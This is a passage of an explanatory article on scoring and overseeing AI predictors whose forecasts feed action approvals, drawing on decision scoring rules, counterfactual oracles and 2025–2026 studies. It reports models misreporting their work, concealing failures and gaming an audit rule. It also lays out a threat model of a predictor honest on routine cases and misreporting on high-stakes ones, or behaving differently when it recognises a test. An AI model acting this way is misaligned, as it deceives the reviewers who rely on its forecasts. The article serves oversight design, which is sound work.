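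Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* that rules of this kind amount to giving or selling an adviser shares in the decision-maker's project. Suppose each share pays $1 if the action succeeds, and the price rises with every share sold. An adviser who expects a 60% chance of success will buy shares until the price reaches 60 cents. The purchase reveals the adviser's estimate, and owning the shares gives the adviser a reason to recommend the best action.

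They also prove that, beyond the recommendation itself, such a rule can reward honesty only about the action's expected value to the decision-maker. If it also rewards accuracy about other details of the outcome, it encourages the predictor to recommend actions whose results are easy to predict. This is a serious limitation for a preview, because a reviewer may need to know whether a robot will break a cup or scratch a table, and the rule can't specifically reward the predictor for getting that right.

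The team also has to assign a value to every outcome, including blocked actions, and measure outcomes correctly. A predictor that benefits from measured success would gain from an action that tampers with the measurement, such as one that makes the SmartVault's camera show a diamond that is no longer there. With the 50% approval threshold and no points for blocked actions, a predictor would earn 0.2 points by reporting a 50% chance of success for an action whose real chance is 45%. Awarding 0.25 points for every blocked action would remove that gain.

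Oesterheld and Conitzer warn against letting any one of several advisers bet against the project, because that adviser would profit from its failure.

### Making predictors compete

Hudson's repair is to score two or more predictors against each other, giving each a score equal to its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. If steering the reviewer towards a predictable action makes all the predictors more accurate, none of them gains from it.

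Suppose two predictors both know the true probabilities, and the reviewer takes the action with the highest forecast from either. If both report A as 0.05, the reviewer takes B and both score zero. If one of them instead reported A honestly, the reviewer would take A, and that predictor would score 0.30 while the other lost 0.30. Overstating B doesn't help either, because the other predictor can report B honestly and outscore it. Hudson proves that the reviewer takes the best action whenever neither predictor can improve its score by changing its report. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum competition achieves this.

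Hudson also tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let the model learn how its forecasts changed the decision. Without competition, the model became more accurate about the chosen actions but less accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With competition, accuracy and results both kept improving. Competition also reduced steering in a model that had already learned to steer.

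The proof assumes that the predictors have the same information, which often won't be true. Suppose both know that A's chance is 0.6, but the first knows that B's is 0.1 and the second believes it is 0.55. If the reviewer averages their forecasts, it chooses A when both report honestly, and both score zero. If the first predictor instead reports A as 0, the average for A falls to 0.3, below the average of 0.325 for B. The reviewer then chooses B, and the first predictor scores about 0.20 because its forecast for B is much more accurate than its rival's.

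Taking the highest forecast from any predictor would prevent this lie, but if the predictors make honest mistakes, the reviewer would keep choosing whichever action one of them had overrated most. Competition also doesn't correct errors the predictors share, because equally wrong predictors tie. Running at least two predictors also takes more compute than running one.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

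A forecast can also change how an action turns out, even if it doesn't change which action the reviewer chooses. For example, an operator who reads that a pump restart will probably fail may abort it at the first small fluctuation.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether there will be a run on a bank. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the published probability is *p*, the real probability becomes

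*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

A forecast is a *fixed point* if it is still accurate after people react to it. This example has three, at 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected losses below are calculated from their formula using squared error.

| Published forecast | Real chance of a bank run | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
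| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The 10% and 90% forecasts get the same score, although the first leaves the bank fairly safe and the second probably ruins it. The best-scoring forecast is 100%, which is inaccurate and makes a run even more likely.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule can reward an inaccurate forecast, even when there is only one fixed point. In their simulations, errors of more than 5% to 10% were common. For forecasts with two possible outcomes, they can design rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as they like, provided the forecast has limited influence, but this is impossible with more than two outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also describes a class of rules that discourages manipulation of two-outcome forecasts.

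Some training methods favour fixed points without a special scoring rule. One is to retrain the predictor repeatedly on the results of its previous forecasts, without rewarding it for changing those results. This makes the forecasts accurate, but it doesn't ensure that the bank ends up at 10% instead of 90%.

Asking what would happen *if a particular action were taken* removes much of the predictor's influence, because the answer no longer depends on which action the reviewer chooses. But the action has to be specific. In Hudson's example, a professor asks how enjoyable lunch would be at each nearby restaurant, and the forecast can still influence which dish the professor orders. Similarly, a request to approve "restart the pump" leaves room for influence if it doesn't specify when the operator should abort.

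Sometimes a forecast ought to help prevent what it predicts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want warnings that don't come true. Suppose a predictor gives a 90% chance of a collision, and the team puts up a barrier that prevents it. Scoring the forecast by squared error would give a loss of 0.81, even though the warning was very useful.

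### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*, a question-answering system that is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, the answer is hidden from people and sent to an automated scorer, which later checks it against what happened. Otherwise, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward, so it can't gain by influencing them.

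The oracle therefore predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody read the forecast, the ideal oracle predicts 6, but publishing this raises the profit to 7.8. A published forecast would have to be 10.5 to be accurate. With training, the network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

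The oracle also learns slowly, because only hidden answers provide feedback. If the system hides 1% of answers, 1,000 questions provide about ten scores. When an answer is hidden, the team can't ask a second oracle the same question and read its answer instead, because the first oracle's prediction might then account for the second one's influence.

Approval has a further problem, because the team can score a forecast of what an action will do only by running the action, so in the hidden cases it must run some actions without anyone having seen their previews. Running actions this way may be acceptable for a robot sorting parcels, but hardly for a chemical plant. Armstrong and O'Rourke make a similar point about asking whether a medical treatment will work, since the answer is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes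 a version in which the hiding happens only inside the system's planning model.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest limiting an oracle to a short list of safe answers. An approval scheme could similarly allow the predictor to answer only "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown". The predictor would have fewer ways to persuade the reviewer, but the reviewer would have almost nothing to inspect, and a one-word answer can still be self-fulfilling.

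### Evidence from language models in 2025 and 2026

Training a language model to please people can make its reports too favourable. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports tests of two small Llama models before and after training for user satisfaction. When the models didn't know whether something was true, they claimed a positive answer in 20.9% of responses before training and 84.5% after. When the truth was negative, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. A reviewer who relied on the trained models would usually get a positive report, even when the truth was unknown or negative.

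Forecasts can also be biased when no decision depends on them. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, the probability that it would fail. The two should add up to 100%, so if a model gives 70% for success and 45% for failure, its estimate for success is 15 points higher than its estimate for failure allows. Fourteen models were biased towards success, by 4 to 17 points, and two towards failure. Training after the initial learning from text made all five models in the Qwen family less optimistic and all four in the Llama family more optimistic.

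These models had nothing to gain from the answers, so the bias isn't evidence that they answered strategically. It still matters for approval. A team can measure a steady bias on test actions and correct for it, but a bias that depends on the decision is much harder to correct.

In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how incentives affect what agents report about their work. They gave nine models 1,532 pairs of tasks. Each pair had a neutral version of a task and a version that added pressure, a reward, weak checking or a conflict between goals. Another language model judged whether the agent had misrepresented the facts available to it. In a sample of 100 cases, its verdicts agreed with people's 97% of the time. These are the results for four of the nine models on long tasks.

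| Model | Misreporting in neutral tasks | Misreporting with an added inducement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 3.1% | 99.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 33.1% | 94.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.3% | 83.3% |

All nine models misreported more with an inducement in all three kinds of task, including long tasks. But some inducements were close to instructions. In one task, the agent's department required it to preserve a review's original conclusion despite contrary evidence. An agent that does this may be following a bad instruction rather than pursuing its own goal. By contrast, *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents that nobody had asked to mislead. All of them sometimes concealed failures from the user after ordinary problems, such as a failed download.

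Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, come closest to testing whether models work out a scoring incentive. They asked models which parts of a question had influenced their answers, then checked some of the claims by changing those parts. In one setup, they mostly checked the parts the model reported as important. Because the measurements were noisy, each check lowered the model's score on average, so the model could score higher by reporting that nothing mattered.

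A simulated agent that maximised its score reported 37% of the factors that mattered as having no influence. It was completely honest when the researchers assigned all the checks without regard to the report, and honest about 98% of the time when they assigned only 10% of the checks this way. The five real models almost always chose the report that scored best when the researchers listed the expected scores, but adapted much less when given only a description of the rules. A team that mostly investigates actions its predictor has flagged as risky gives the predictor a similar incentive to flag fewer, and can reduce that incentive by also checking a random sample.

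### The case for doubt

None of these experiments tested whether a model changes its forecast of an action's consequences to get the action approved. *OptimismBench* has forecasts without decisions, and *DecepEval* tests reports about an agent's work. Strategic forecasting may not be a practical problem yet. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) discusses a related strategy, distorting probabilities to improve the chance of winning a forecasting contest. Human contestants have done this, but according to the paper, it is unclear whether language models do.

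Much of the evidence also has simpler explanations. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes goal-directed deception from misleading output caused by training or statistical patterns. The robot models that predicted success for failing actions were trained mostly on successes, and their training did not reward them for getting actions approved. Adding failures to the training data will improve these predictors more than designing an elaborate scoring rule.

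This argument is weaker for language models trained on approval. Training can teach a model to give favourable reports even if the model never plans to influence anyone, and those reports can still lead a reviewer to approve a harmful action. The models in the audit experiment also followed the incentive once they knew the scores. More capable models may be able to work out the scores themselves.

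### Why a good record is not enough

Suppose a predictor earns one point when the reviewer approves a routine action and 50 when the reviewer approves a major one. If it misreports, it has a 10% chance of being caught and losing 100 points in future approvals, so its expected loss is ten points. A predictor that maximised its points would be honest about every routine action and misreport the major ones whenever honesty would get them blocked.

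A predictor that is honest only about routine actions would have the same record on those actions as a fully honest one. If a team initially thinks there is a 5% chance that it has such a predictor, 3,000 accurate routine forecasts give it no reason to lower that estimate. The 3/*n* bound doesn't help, because it covers only future actions that resemble the past ones, and this predictor behaves differently when the stakes change.

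*DecepEval* shows that good behaviour in neutral conditions can be a poor guide to behaviour under an inducement. On long tasks, Grok 4.5 had the second-lowest rate of misreporting in neutral conditions and the highest with an inducement. Claude Opus 5 had the highest neutral rate, but six of the other eight models misreported more than it did with an inducement.

Important decisions may also be harder, which can make reports less reliable even if incentives stay the same. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) reports that models' scores for deceptive behaviour rose as questions became more difficult. Weaker models such as GPT-4.1 mini began to show this behaviour on fairly small problems, while stronger models such as o4-mini showed it only on larger ones. A record built on easy cases could therefore contain no sign of the behaviour.

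A team can test the predictor on simulated high-stakes decisions with known outcomes, including some where an honest forecast would block an action the agent has a strong incentive to take. The results aren't conclusive if the predictor can recognise a test and behave differently in real use. For the most dangerous actions, it is safer to use a predictor with no stake in approval, such as a fixed simulator or a separate model trained only on recorded data. The team should choose that model by its accuracy on known successes and failures, never by how many of its forecasts led to approval.
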